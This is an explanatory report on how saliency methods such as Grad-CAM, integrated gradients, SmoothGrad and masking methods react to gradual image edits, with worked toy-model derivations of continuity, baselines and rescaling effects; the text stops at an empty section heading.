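# How Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and other saliency methods respond to gradual changes in image content

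## Saliency maps and what it means for them to follow image content

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel or region of one image by its importance to one output of a machine learning model. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the image, with strong colours where the scores are high. Vision researchers also use the term for maps of where people look first in a picture, which this report does not cover. Engineers use saliency maps to check what a model relies on, and some people would like to use them as evidence. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace that rejects a customer's photograph as AI-generated. If the customer appeals, a moderator needs something to show besides a single number.

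A saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong about the model, so researchers have devised ways to test maps. One is to change the image gradually and observe how the map changes. If someone fades a pair of glasses onto a face in twenty small steps, the map should also change in small steps, and it should change because the glasses affect the model's output. Researchers have only partly tested whether the popular methods behave this way, because the experiment designed to find out covered Grad-CAM but not integrated gradients or SmoothGrad.

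### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for brightness and colour. An image classifier takes in these numbers and produces a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". During training, software adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples, so nobody writes the classifier's rules by hand.

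The raw score for a class is its logit. A logit can be any number, so a standard formula converts it into a confidence, the probability the model assigns to the class. With only two classes (glasses or no glasses), the formula is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 0 becomes a confidence of 0.5, a logit of 4 becomes 0.98 and a logit of 8 becomes 0.9997, so doubling the logit from 4 to 8 barely changes the confidence. This matters because many methods explain the logit, while some tests of those methods track the confidence.

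The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the logit would rise or fall if that pixel's value increased by a tiny amount. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, so software can compute all of these rates in one backward pass through the chain. The rates hold only for very small changes to the image, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if someone painted over half of it.

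An explainer is a method that produces saliency maps post hoc, meaning for a model that has already been trained. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, contrast the post-hoc approach with building interpretability into the structure of the model. A post-hoc saliency map therefore depends on both the model and the explainer, and either could be responsible when the map changes abruptly between two similar images.

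### Three families of explainer

The simplest saliency methods use gradients at the pixels. The vanilla gradient method uses the gradient itself as the map. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline (a reference input, often a black image) to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the baseline.

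Class activation maps come from deeper inside the network. Grad-CAM, the best known, uses the last convolutional layer, which produces coarse grids of numbers showing where in the image various visual patterns occur. It weights each grid by the gradient of the class logit and adds the grids into one blurry heatmap.

Masking methods need only the model's outputs. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. LIME switches patches of the image off and on and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches are visible. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of sum, but weights the masked images so that the scores approximate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players.

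These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that much of this disagreement is not error. Integrated gradients with a black baseline measures what changed relative to black, while the vanilla gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, so the two maps need not match. The requirement that a map change when the image changes may therefore mean different things for different methods.

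### Continuity

Montavon and colleagues gave the demand for steadiness a definition. If two data points are nearly equivalent, the explanations of their predictions should be nearly equivalent too. They call this explanation continuity, and they measure the lack of it with a ratio:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert R(x) - R(x') \rVert_1}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

Here x and x′ are two images, and R(x) and R(x′) are their saliency maps. The numerator adds up how much each pixel's score differs between the two maps, and the denominator is the Euclidean distance between the images' pixel values. The largest value of this ratio over all pairs of images is the most that the saliency map changes per unit of change in the input, so a low value is good.

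A toy model from the same paper shows how the ratio can go wrong. The model takes an image with two pixels and outputs the brighter of the two values, max(x₁, x₂). Its output is 1.01 for both the image (1.01, 1.00) and the image (1.00, 1.01). But the gradient is (1, 0) for the first image and (0, 1) for the second, because only the brighter pixel affects the output. The maps differ by 2 and the images differ by about 0.014, so the ratio is about 141. If the pixel values are ten times closer together, the ratio is about 1,414, and it grows without limit as the values get closer.

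Montavon and colleagues found a similar result with a trained network. They slid a handwritten "2" from left to right and tracked the relevance scores in each quarter of the image. The network's output varied relatively little, but the scores from sensitivity analysis, which squares the gradient, varied strongly. So did those from simple Taylor decomposition, which multiplies the gradient by the distance from a reference point. Only the scores from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, were reasonably continuous.

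The definition assumes that the model itself is continuous, as Montavon and colleagues point out. If the output jumps between two nearly equal images, it would be odd to require the explanation to stay nearly the same. Later work often builds a stricter form of this assumption into the test. For instance, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares an image only with perturbed copies for which the model's prediction stays locally consistent.

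Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of this requirement. The stronger, Lipschitz stability, caps the ratio for every pair of images at the same fixed number. The weaker, continuity, only rules out jumps in the map, so a map could satisfy it and still change very fast. The ratio also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in a map by ten raises the ratio tenfold, though the heatmap looks the same, so anyone comparing explainers has to put their maps on a common scale first.

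### Where continuity sits among other virtues

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) list continuity as one of twelve properties of a good explanation, which they use to sort the evaluation practices in 361 papers from 2014 to 2020. Six properties concern the content of an explanation: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (roughly, how hard the features in the explanation are to understand). Three concern its presentation: compactness, composition and confidence (meaning that the explanation comes with some measure of certainty). The other three concern the user: context, coherence and controllability.

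Their short definition of continuity is that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Their longer definition requires the explanation to stay stable under a slight edit only if the model's output also barely changes, a condition close to the one Montavon and colleagues assumed. The two-pixel toy model meets that condition perfectly, but its gradient still does not stay stable.

Continuity is easy to confuse with consistency, coherence and correctness. Consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations. A masking method can be inconsistent if it draws new random masks on every run. Coherence is agreement with what people already believe, so a map that highlights the glasses scores well whether or not the model uses them. Correctness, or faithfulness, is how well the map matches what drives the model's output.

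Nauta and colleagues also found that a third of the 312 papers introducing a new method supported it only with hand-picked examples. The papers that measured something most often measured coherence and a form of completeness, and continuity was not in the top five. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, still bases its evaluation on the list and tests continuity as stability under slight variations of the input.

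### A face gains glasses

The ratio's denominator is the pixel distance between images, which differs from what most people mean by "similar images". To close this gap, Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024) proposed "semantic continuity" in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, the principle that images with similar meanings should have similar explanations. They tested it with edit series, which are sequences of images that apply the same edit to one starting image with increasing strength. The unedited first image is the reference image. In their main example, it is a computer-generated face without glasses, and a generative model gradually adds the glasses.

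Each step can change three things. Pixel values change, mostly around the eyes. The meaning of the picture shifts from a face without glasses towards a face with them. The model's output may also change, with its confidence in "with glasses" rising.

Pixel values and the meaning of an image can change by very different amounts, although they change together in a well-behaved series. Shifting a whole face one pixel to the left changes a large share of the pixel values without affecting what the picture means. Adding glasses with a thin wire frame changes the meaning but alters few pixels.

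An image's meaning can also change while the output stays the same. In one of the series that Huang and colleagues examined, the glasses were plainly visible by the end, but the classifier still put the face in the "no glasses" class. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, created this situation deliberately. They pasted a dog into a scene and adjusted its pixels slightly, so that it still looked like a dog but the network's output was almost the same as without it. In their example, the logit vector moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with its length of 31.9.

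A model's output can also change greatly when the image content barely changes, which is perhaps more worrying. Kuturin and colleagues took 3,000 photographs, half of them AI-generated, and put each through eight compression histories, such as saving it again as a JPEG. Compression removes some detail, but the photograph still shows the same thing. Yet for one of their detectors, the probability of "AI-generated" varied by 0.9988 across the eight versions of the median photograph. A continuous function can behave this way, because continuity rules out jumps but does not limit how steep the slope can be.

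### Why a steady map need not be a faithful one

When the glasses appear and the model's output does not change, a map meant to follow the meaning of the image should change, but a map meant to follow the model should stay roughly the same, because a faithful map would not highlight glasses that the model does not respond to. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem. Their first definition ties the map to the strength of the edit and assumes a perfect classifier. For imperfect classifiers, they replaced it with one that ties the map to the model's confidence.

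Researchers assess continuity by comparing maps with each other, and faithfulness by comparing a map with the model. They can test faithfulness on a single image, for example by deleting the highlighted region and checking whether the logit falls. Neither property implies the other. An explainer that returns the same blob in the middle of the frame for every image has a ratio of exactly zero, the best possible score, but its maps contain no information about any model. An edge map, which traces the outlines in a picture, is also computed without the model, yet it changes gradually and in the right place as the glasses fade in and their outlines strengthen. Kuturin and colleagues use both of these maps as controls, together with random noise, and accept an explainer only if deleting what it highlights moves the detector's logit more than deleting what the best control highlights.

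A gradient can also be discontinuous and still be faithful to the model, for the narrow question of what a tiny change in the input would do. In the toy model with two pixels, the gradient flips from one pixel to the other because the model itself switches from one to the other, and it answers that question correctly on both sides of the switch.

### Which study tested what

No study in the table below covers every explainer under every kind of change. Huang and colleagues did not include integrated gradients or SmoothGrad in their semantic-continuity experiment, so the evidence on those two methods comes from other designs, mainly single pasted objects and small perturbations. In their shape experiments, Huang and colleagues published scores on rotation, contrast and the circle-to-triangle series for RISE, LIME and Grad-CAM, but not for KernelSHAP.

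| Study | Explainers tested | Change to the image | Gradual series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montavon and colleagues | Sensitivity analysis, simple Taylor decomposition, layer-wise relevance propagation | Handwritten digit slides sideways | Yes |
| Yang and Kim | Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and others | One object present or absent | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Grad-CAM, RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP (scores for faces only); **no integrated gradients, no SmoothGrad** | Rotation, fading contrast, circle to triangle, face gains glasses | Yes |
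| *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* | Vanilla gradient, integrated gradients | Small perturbations with a locally consistent prediction | No |
| Kuturin and colleagues | Fifteen methods, including Grad-CAM variants and masking methods, plus three model-blind controls | Deletion of the region each map highlights | No; tests faithfulness |

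## How gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients react to an edit

Huang and colleagues did not test integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, but part of how these methods react to an edit follows from their formulas. For a model small enough to solve by hand, we can calculate exactly how the saliency map changes with the image. These results are derived rather than measured, and a trained network can behave in ways that no two-pixel model does. Still, they help separate changes caused by the saliency method from changes caused by the model.

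### The three formulas

The vanilla gradient scores each pixel by the partial derivative of the class score S:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The only choice is which output to differentiate.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that gradient maps look noisy because the derivatives fluctuate sharply between almost identical images. They moved one image a tiny distance in a random direction, too little for a person to notice, and plotted the derivatives at one pixel along the way. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

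SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations out over n noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each ε is a fresh set of draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which Smilkov and colleagues express as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Judging by eye on Inception v3, an image classifier, they thought 10–20% noise best balanced sharpness against the structure of the original image, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The best noise level varied between images. Researchers still use similar settings. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) used 10% noise and 50 copies, and *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) used 15% and 100 in its main comparison.

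Integrated gradients addresses a different weakness. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero, if the output has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a baseline x′ and accumulate gradients on the way to the image x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(z(\alpha)\big) \, d\alpha, \qquad z(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, x' + \alpha\, x$$

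Here F is the model's output, ∂_iF is its derivative with respect to pixel i, and z(α) blends from the baseline at α = 0 to the image at α = 1. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for object recognition. They found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

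The scores satisfy a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. Along the path, each pixel changes at the rate x_i − x′_i, so the output changes at the rate Σ(x_i − x′_i) ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating that rate along the path gives the total change in the output. Sarpong and Commey point out that any path between the two images would give the same total, but would divide it differently among the pixels.

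If the baseline stays fixed and an edit raises the logit by 3, completeness means that the integrated gradients scores must rise by 3 in total. This follows from subtracting the equation for the original image from the equation for the edited one. The map must therefore change whenever the output does. It can also change a great deal when the output stays the same, if increases at some pixels cancel decreases at others.

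### One pixel overtakes another

The two-pixel model from Montavon and colleagues, f = max(x₁, x₂), is a simple test of all three methods. Suppose x₂ stays at 1 while x₁ falls slowly from 1.10 to 0.90. The vanilla gradient is (1, 0) until x₁ falls below x₂, and then it jumps to (0, 1).

SmoothGrad replaces the jump with a slope. In each noisy copy, the gradient is (1, 0) if the first pixel is still brighter after the noise and (0, 1) if it is not. The first pixel's average score is therefore the probability that it stays brighter. The difference between two independent noise values has a standard deviation of σ√2, so this probability is

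$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.05, the result is about 0.64, so the map is (0.64, 0.36). When the pixels are equal, the map is (0.5, 0.5).

For the images (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), SmoothGrad at σ = 0.1 lowers the continuity ratio from about 141 to about 8. The ratio stays near 8 as the two images get closer. The largest possible ratio for this model is about 0.8/σ, so doubling σ halves that maximum.

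The integrated gradients map still jumps with a black baseline. Every image on the path is a darker copy of the input, so the same pixel is brighter throughout, the gradient stays constant, and averaging it changes nothing. The map is (x₁, 0) while the first pixel is brighter and switches to (0, x₂) once the second is.

A baseline with unequal pixels removes this jump. With the baseline (0.5, 0), for example, the first pixel starts out brighter. If it ends up dimmer, the path must cross the line x₁ = x₂. The path before the crossing contributes to the first pixel's score, and the path after it to the second's. When x₁ is only just below x₂, the crossing comes very near the end of the path, so the map has barely changed. The table gives the first pixel's score at five points in the edit, calculated from the formulas.

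| Method | x₁ = 1.10 | x₁ = 1.05 | x₁ = 1.00 | x₁ = 0.95 | x₁ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.10 | 1.05 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0.5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

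The slope can still be steep. With a baseline of (0.01, 0), the crossing is halfway along the path when x₁ is only 0.01 below x₂, so most of the score passes from one pixel to the other as the gap between x₁ and x₂ changes by a few hundredths. In an edit series with twenty steps, that would look just like a jump.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar example, the model min(x₁, x₂) with a black baseline and the image (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first pixel, while a method based on Shapley values assigns half to each, and they call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". A gradual edit gives some reason to choose, because as x₁ rises past 3, the integrated gradients map flips from almost (3, 0) to (0, 3), while the two Shapley scores stay equal to each other.

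How far this carries over to real networks depends on where their gradients jump. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the gradient can jump wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Montavon and colleagues note that in a ReLU network without biases (constants added inside the network), multiplying every pixel by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. In such a network, no ReLU switches as the image is scaled up from black, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals the gradient times the pixel value, and its map jumps almost wherever the gradient does. This case is extreme because most trained networks have biases, which move the switching points away from the black image.

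Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved that integrated gradients may fail to be Lipschitz if the model contains ReLU or max operations, meaning that no fixed number caps how fast the map changes. They also proved that if the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and a pixel's derivative never exceeds M, that pixel's score changes by at most M + rL/2 per unit of change in the image, where r is the range of values the pixel can take. The limit on the gradient's rate of change rules out the sudden switches in the max example.

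### A linear model

A linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, is the opposite extreme because it has no switches. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is w for every image. SmoothGrad averages n copies of w, which also gives w. Neither map changes under any edit, even painting the whole image grey, so the continuity ratio is zero.

For a linear model, integrated gradients gives each pixel the score w_i(x_i − x′_i), where x′ is the baseline. When an edit changes a pixel, its score changes by the weight times the change in the pixel, and all other scores stay the same. Suppose a linear glasses detector has a weight of −4 at a pixel on the bridge of the nose, because dark pixels there suggest a frame. As the frame fades in, the pixel darkens from 0.8 to 0.3, which raises the logit by 2. The vanilla gradient stays at −4. The integrated gradients score rises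 from −3.2 to −1.2 with a black baseline, and from 0.8 to 2.8 with a white one.

The change is 2 either way, but the two heatmaps would look different. With the white baseline, evidence for glasses appears and grows. With the black baseline, evidence against glasses weakens, and if the frame becomes completely black, the pixel's score is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels get no score from a black baseline even if the model relies on them. Someone who looks only for bright spots could conclude that the detector ignores the glasses.

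A linear model's gradient map correctly stays the same when the image is edited, because a tiny change to a given pixel has the same effect on the output in every image. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad can therefore fail a test of semantic continuity even when the model responds to the edit perfectly.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* has bounds that cover this case and somewhat more complicated ones. They apply to a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function of the weighted sum. If the image changes by a distance d, then

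$$\text{change in gradient map} \le \sup|H''| \, \lVert w \rVert^2 \, d$$

$$\text{change in IG map} \le \left( \sup|H'| \, \lVert w \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup|H''| \, \lVert w \rVert^2 \, \lVert x - x' \rVert \right) d$$

H′ is the function's slope, H″ is its curvature, and "sup" means the largest value. A linear model has no curvature, so the first bound is zero and the second is ‖w‖ times d. In this setting, gradient maps change only where the model is curved, but integrated gradients maps also change wherever it has a slope.

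### Fading contrast

The choice of baseline matters a lot when an edit changes contrast. We can fade an object on a uniform grey background b by mixing the image x with the background, x_t = b + t(x − b). At t = 1 the object has full contrast, and at t = 0 only the grey is left.

If the baseline is the same grey, the path to a faded image is simply the first part of the path to the full image. Substituting x_t into the formula for integrated gradients gives

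$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x_t) = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^t \frac{\partial F(b + s(x - b))}{\partial x_i} \, ds$$

The edit changes only the upper limit of the integral. As t falls, the integral covers less of the path, so the score changes continuously even where the gradient jumps, and it reaches zero when the object is gone. The score shrinks steadily if the derivative keeps the same sign along the path, but it can grow for a while first if the sign changes.

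The gradient and integrated gradients react differently to falling contrast in a one-pixel model from Sundararajan and colleagues. The model, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the background is 0 and the object is 2. As the contrast falls from 100% to 50%, the output and the integrated gradients score both stay at 1. Below 50%, both fall linearly to 0. The vanilla gradient is 0 at full contrast, because the output is flat there, and jumps to 1 when the contrast drops below 50%, just as the output starts to fall.

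With a black baseline and a grey background, the path starts at black and brightens the whole picture, including the background, so background pixels can get scores at every stage of the fade. The paths to two differently faded images share only their starting point. At t = 0 the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for grey and for black, so the map may fade into the map of a blank grey image rather than to zero.

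In the max model, let the object pixel be 0.8 and the background pixel 0.5. With a grey baseline, the object's score is 0.3 at full contrast and 0.15 at half contrast, and it approaches 0 as the object vanishes. With a black baseline, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.65 and then approaches 0.5, so it loses less than 40% of its value as the object vanishes. With this baseline, a black object has a score of zero at full contrast and usually gains a score as it fades into the grey.

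Sarpong and Commey describe other baselines, including the average training image (a uniform grey for the ImageNet photo collection), many random training images and a blurred copy of the image. Averaging over many varied baselines would also remove the jump in the max example, because almost none of them would have exactly equal pixels. But in a series of edits, a blurred copy changes along with the image, so the total change in the scores no longer equals the change in the output.

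### Probabilities, absolute values and display scales

The choice of output also affects the map. Smilkov and colleagues differentiate the class score, while Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a confidence. With two classes, the gradient of the confidence p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. That factor is 0.25 at a logit of 0, about 0.018 at a logit of 4 and about 0.0003 at a logit of 8.

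Gradient maps of a model's confidence can badly distort an edit series. Suppose a one-layer model's logit for "with glasses" rises from −4 to 4 as the glasses fade in, so its confidence rises from 2% to 98%. The gradient map of the confidence becomes about 14 times stronger by the middle of the series, then returns to its original values. The distance between the first and last maps is therefore zero, even though the model's prediction has reversed.

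Integrated gradients does not have this problem. For the one-layer model, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* gives an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \left[ H(w \cdot x) - H(w \cdot x') \right] \frac{w_i (x_i - x'_i)}{w \cdot (x - x')}$$

The term in square brackets is the total change in confidence from the baseline, and the fraction is the pixel's share of the change in the logit. When the logit rises from 4 to 8, the scores for the logit rise by 4 in total, but those for the confidence rise by less than 0.02. With more than two classes, the gradient of a confidence also includes the gradients of the other classes' logits, so an edit can change the map's pattern as well as its strength.

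Many researchers then discard the gradient's sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer saliency maps for ImageNet photographs, possibly because the sign depends on context. For a model that recognises balls, the gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a darker one.

SmoothGrad's result depends on whether the software takes absolute values of the gradients before or after averaging them. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's average output over noisy copies of the image. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

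For example, suppose the output is |x|, where x is the ball's brightness minus the background's, and the ball darkens gradually from white to black on a grey background. The signed average of the gradient moves smoothly from about 1 through 0 to about −1. Its absolute value dips to zero in the middle, where the ball is invisible. But the average of the absolute values stays at 1, so a map that uses it does not change during the edit.

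Rescaling can also hide a reaction. To compare maps, researchers often rescale each one so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the fading example, if the derivatives are constant along the path, all the scores from integrated gradients shrink by the same factor. The rescaled maps are then identical at every contrast above zero, even 1%.

Rescaling can also make a change appear in the wrong place. Suppose three pixels have scores of 0, 1 and 2, which are rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1. If an edit raises the last score to 4, the rescaled scores are 0, 0.25 and 1. The pixel that changed looks the same, and the middle pixel, which did not change, has lost half its brightness. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping extreme scores at about the 99th percentile, because otherwise a few outliers can turn the rest of the map almost black. This helps with single outliers, but the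 cap still varies from one image to the next.

### What averaging over noise can guarantee

Noise turned the jump in the max example into a slope, and general theorems also limit how fast SmoothGrad scores can change. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a SmoothGrad score changes by at most h/(2σ) per unit of change in the image, where h is the largest value of the derivative. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives a different limit, 2F/σ², for a model whose output never exceeds F in size. In the max model with σ = 0.1, h is 1, so the first limit is 5, fairly close to the steepest actual rate of about 4. In a network with very large derivatives, however, that limit could be high enough to permit changes that look like jumps.

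These theorems concern the exact average, which would require infinitely many noisy copies. With 50 copies and a true score of 0.64, the random error in the max example is typically about 0.07. If x₁ then falls by 0.01, the true score falls by less than 0.03, so drawing new noise for each image would hide the effect of the edit. Researchers can avoid this by reusing the same 50 noise patterns throughout a series. But each noisy copy then switches from one pixel to the other at a different point in the series, so the SmoothGrad score changes in many jumps of 0.02 instead of the plain gradient's single large jump.

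Noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add noise to SmoothGrad maps, and puts their share at about 12.6% in a simple experiment. The share depends on the image, so it can change over a series of edits. At 15% noise, a mid-grey pixel leaves the valid range about 0.1% of the time, but a black pixel leaves it half the time. When a black frame fades onto a face, the map may change partly because the network is processing more out-of-range values.

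Adding more noise makes the SmoothGrad map steadier but moves it further from the original gradient. At a gap of 0.05 in the max model, the gradient is (1, 0), while SmoothGrad gives (0.64, 0.36) at σ = 0.1 and (0.57, 0.43) at σ = 0.2. With very strong noise, it approaches (0.5, 0.5) for every image. Ye and Farnia proved that the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the original gradient grows at most in proportion to σ, and in their experiments it consistently increased with the noise.

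Their evidence for steadiness comes from retraining networks, not from editing images. They trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 images and compared the networks' maps of the same photograph using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Noise raised the average similarity from 0.163 to 0.227 for gradient maps and from 0.270 to 0.326 for integrated gradients. They note that this kind of steadiness does not imply robustness to deliberately chosen changes to the image.

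The most concrete guarantee comes from Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. Their procedure works with any explainer. It first reduces each map to a yes-or-no label for every pixel, according to whether the pixel is among the top K% of scores. It then computes the map for 100 noisy copies of the image and counts how often each pixel gets each label. If one label is frequent enough, the procedure certifies it, and otherwise it abstains. The certified label stays the same for every image within a distance of

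$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where τ is the required frequency and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It covers only the label produced by this voting procedure, so the original map could still change, and so could the scores behind an unchanged label.

A distance of 0.10 is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, each value can change by about 0.00026, roughly a fifteenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Adding a pair of glasses that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.3 in all three colour channels moves the image about 16.4 from the original. If that edit is split into twenty equal steps, each step covers about 0.82, eight times the certified distance. A certificate can show that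 a label stays the same under imperceptible changes, but it is almost irrelevant to how a map reacts to glasses.

Even at this tiny distance, Anani and colleagues could certify almost no pixels in vanilla gradient or integrated gradients maps computed at the input pixels of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. At the network's last spatial layer, the vanilla gradient was among the most robust methods they tested, but its maps were nearly constant grid patterns. When the researchers put four photographs of different classes in a grid, those maps were no better than chance at locating the one that contained the target class.

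## How Grad-CAM and the masking methods react to an edit

Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid inside the network, while RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP hide whole regions of the image and record how the output changes. Working with larger pieces avoids much of the jumpiness of pixel gradients, but it brings new problems. A Grad-CAM map can be completely blank, and a masking method can give two different maps for the same image.

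### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM combines grids of numbers called feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take these maps from the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. Let A^k be the k-th feature map in that layer, Z the number of cells in each map, and y^c the logit for class c.

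Grad-CAM first computes g, the gradient of the logit with respect to each cell, and averages it over each feature map:

$$g_{ij}^k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^k}{Z}$$

This gives one weight per feature map. The method then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

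Finally, bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image by blending the values of neighbouring cells. None of these steps is random, so the same image always gets the same map.

### Why the weights can stay fixed

ResNet-18, which Huang and colleagues used for their face experiment, averages each of its last feature maps into a single number and passes these numbers through one linear layer:

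$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

Increasing any cell of feature map k by a small amount changes the logit by w_k/Z times that amount, whatever the image shows, so the Grad-CAM weight is always w_k/Z. Selvaraju and colleagues proved this to show that Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, an older method that takes its weights directly from the linear layer.

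With fixed weights, the Grad-CAM map changes only when the activations (the numbers in the feature maps) change. Convolutions, averages and ReLUs are all continuous, so when the pixels change gradually, the activations and the map can change steeply but do not jump. The vanilla gradient can jump when a ReLU switches on or off. Grad-CAM avoids this in ResNet-18 because there is no ReLU between the last feature maps and the logit.

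The gradient of a class logit at ResNet-18's last spatial layer does not depend on the position or the image, which probably also explains why Anani and colleagues found nearly constant vanilla gradient maps there.

Fixed weights also give Grad-CAM a property similar to completeness in integrated gradients. Before the ReLU sets negative cells to zero, the cells add up to y^c − b^c, so an edit that raises the logit by 3 also raises their sum by 3.

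This all assumes that the software differentiates the logit. The face classifier's last step converts the logit to a confidence. If the software differentiates the confidence instead, the map fades as the classifier becomes more certain, as a vanilla gradient map does.

The argument can fail in a network with nonlinear layers after the last feature maps. Suppose a network averages one feature map into a number F and outputs ReLU(F − 1). While F is below 1, the gradient is zero and the Grad-CAM map is empty. Once F passes 1, the whole feature map appears in the Grad-CAM map at once, with scores that add up to about 1, even though the logit is barely above 0. Huang and colleagues used a convolutional network with two hidden layers to classify circles and triangles. If that network has a nonlinear layer after its last feature maps, its Grad-CAM maps could jump in this way.

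### Empty maps

Even with fixed weights, a map is blank if the weighted sum is negative in every cell. Suppose a network has one feature map for spectacle frames, with weight 2, and one for bare skin around the eyes, with weight −1. As the glasses fade in, the frame activation in a cell over the eyes rises from 0 to 3 and the skin activation falls from 4 to 1. The weighted sum in that cell rises steadily from −4 to 5 (leaving out the constant factor 1/Z). If every other cell stays negative and the edit has twenty equal steps, the map is blank for the first eight, although the logit rises at every step.

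Rescaling makes this worse. At step 9 the cell's score is only 0.05, but that is the highest in the map, so software that sets the maximum to 1 displays the cell at full brightness from that step to the end of the series.

Huang and colleagues found that the first few Grad-CAM maps in their circle-to-triangle series were empty, and they partly attribute Grad-CAM's lower scores in that test to this. Empty maps are identical, so the distance between them is zero even if the model's output has changed.

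Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to remove negative totals because they want only the features that support the class, and they expect negative regions to belong to other classes. When they left out the ReLU, their error rate for locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from about 60% to 75%. Removing negative totals makes sense when there are many possible classes, but with only two, evidence against "with glasses" is evidence for "no glasses", so a map for one class leaves out the evidence that moves the decision toward the other.

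### A grid of 32-pixel cells

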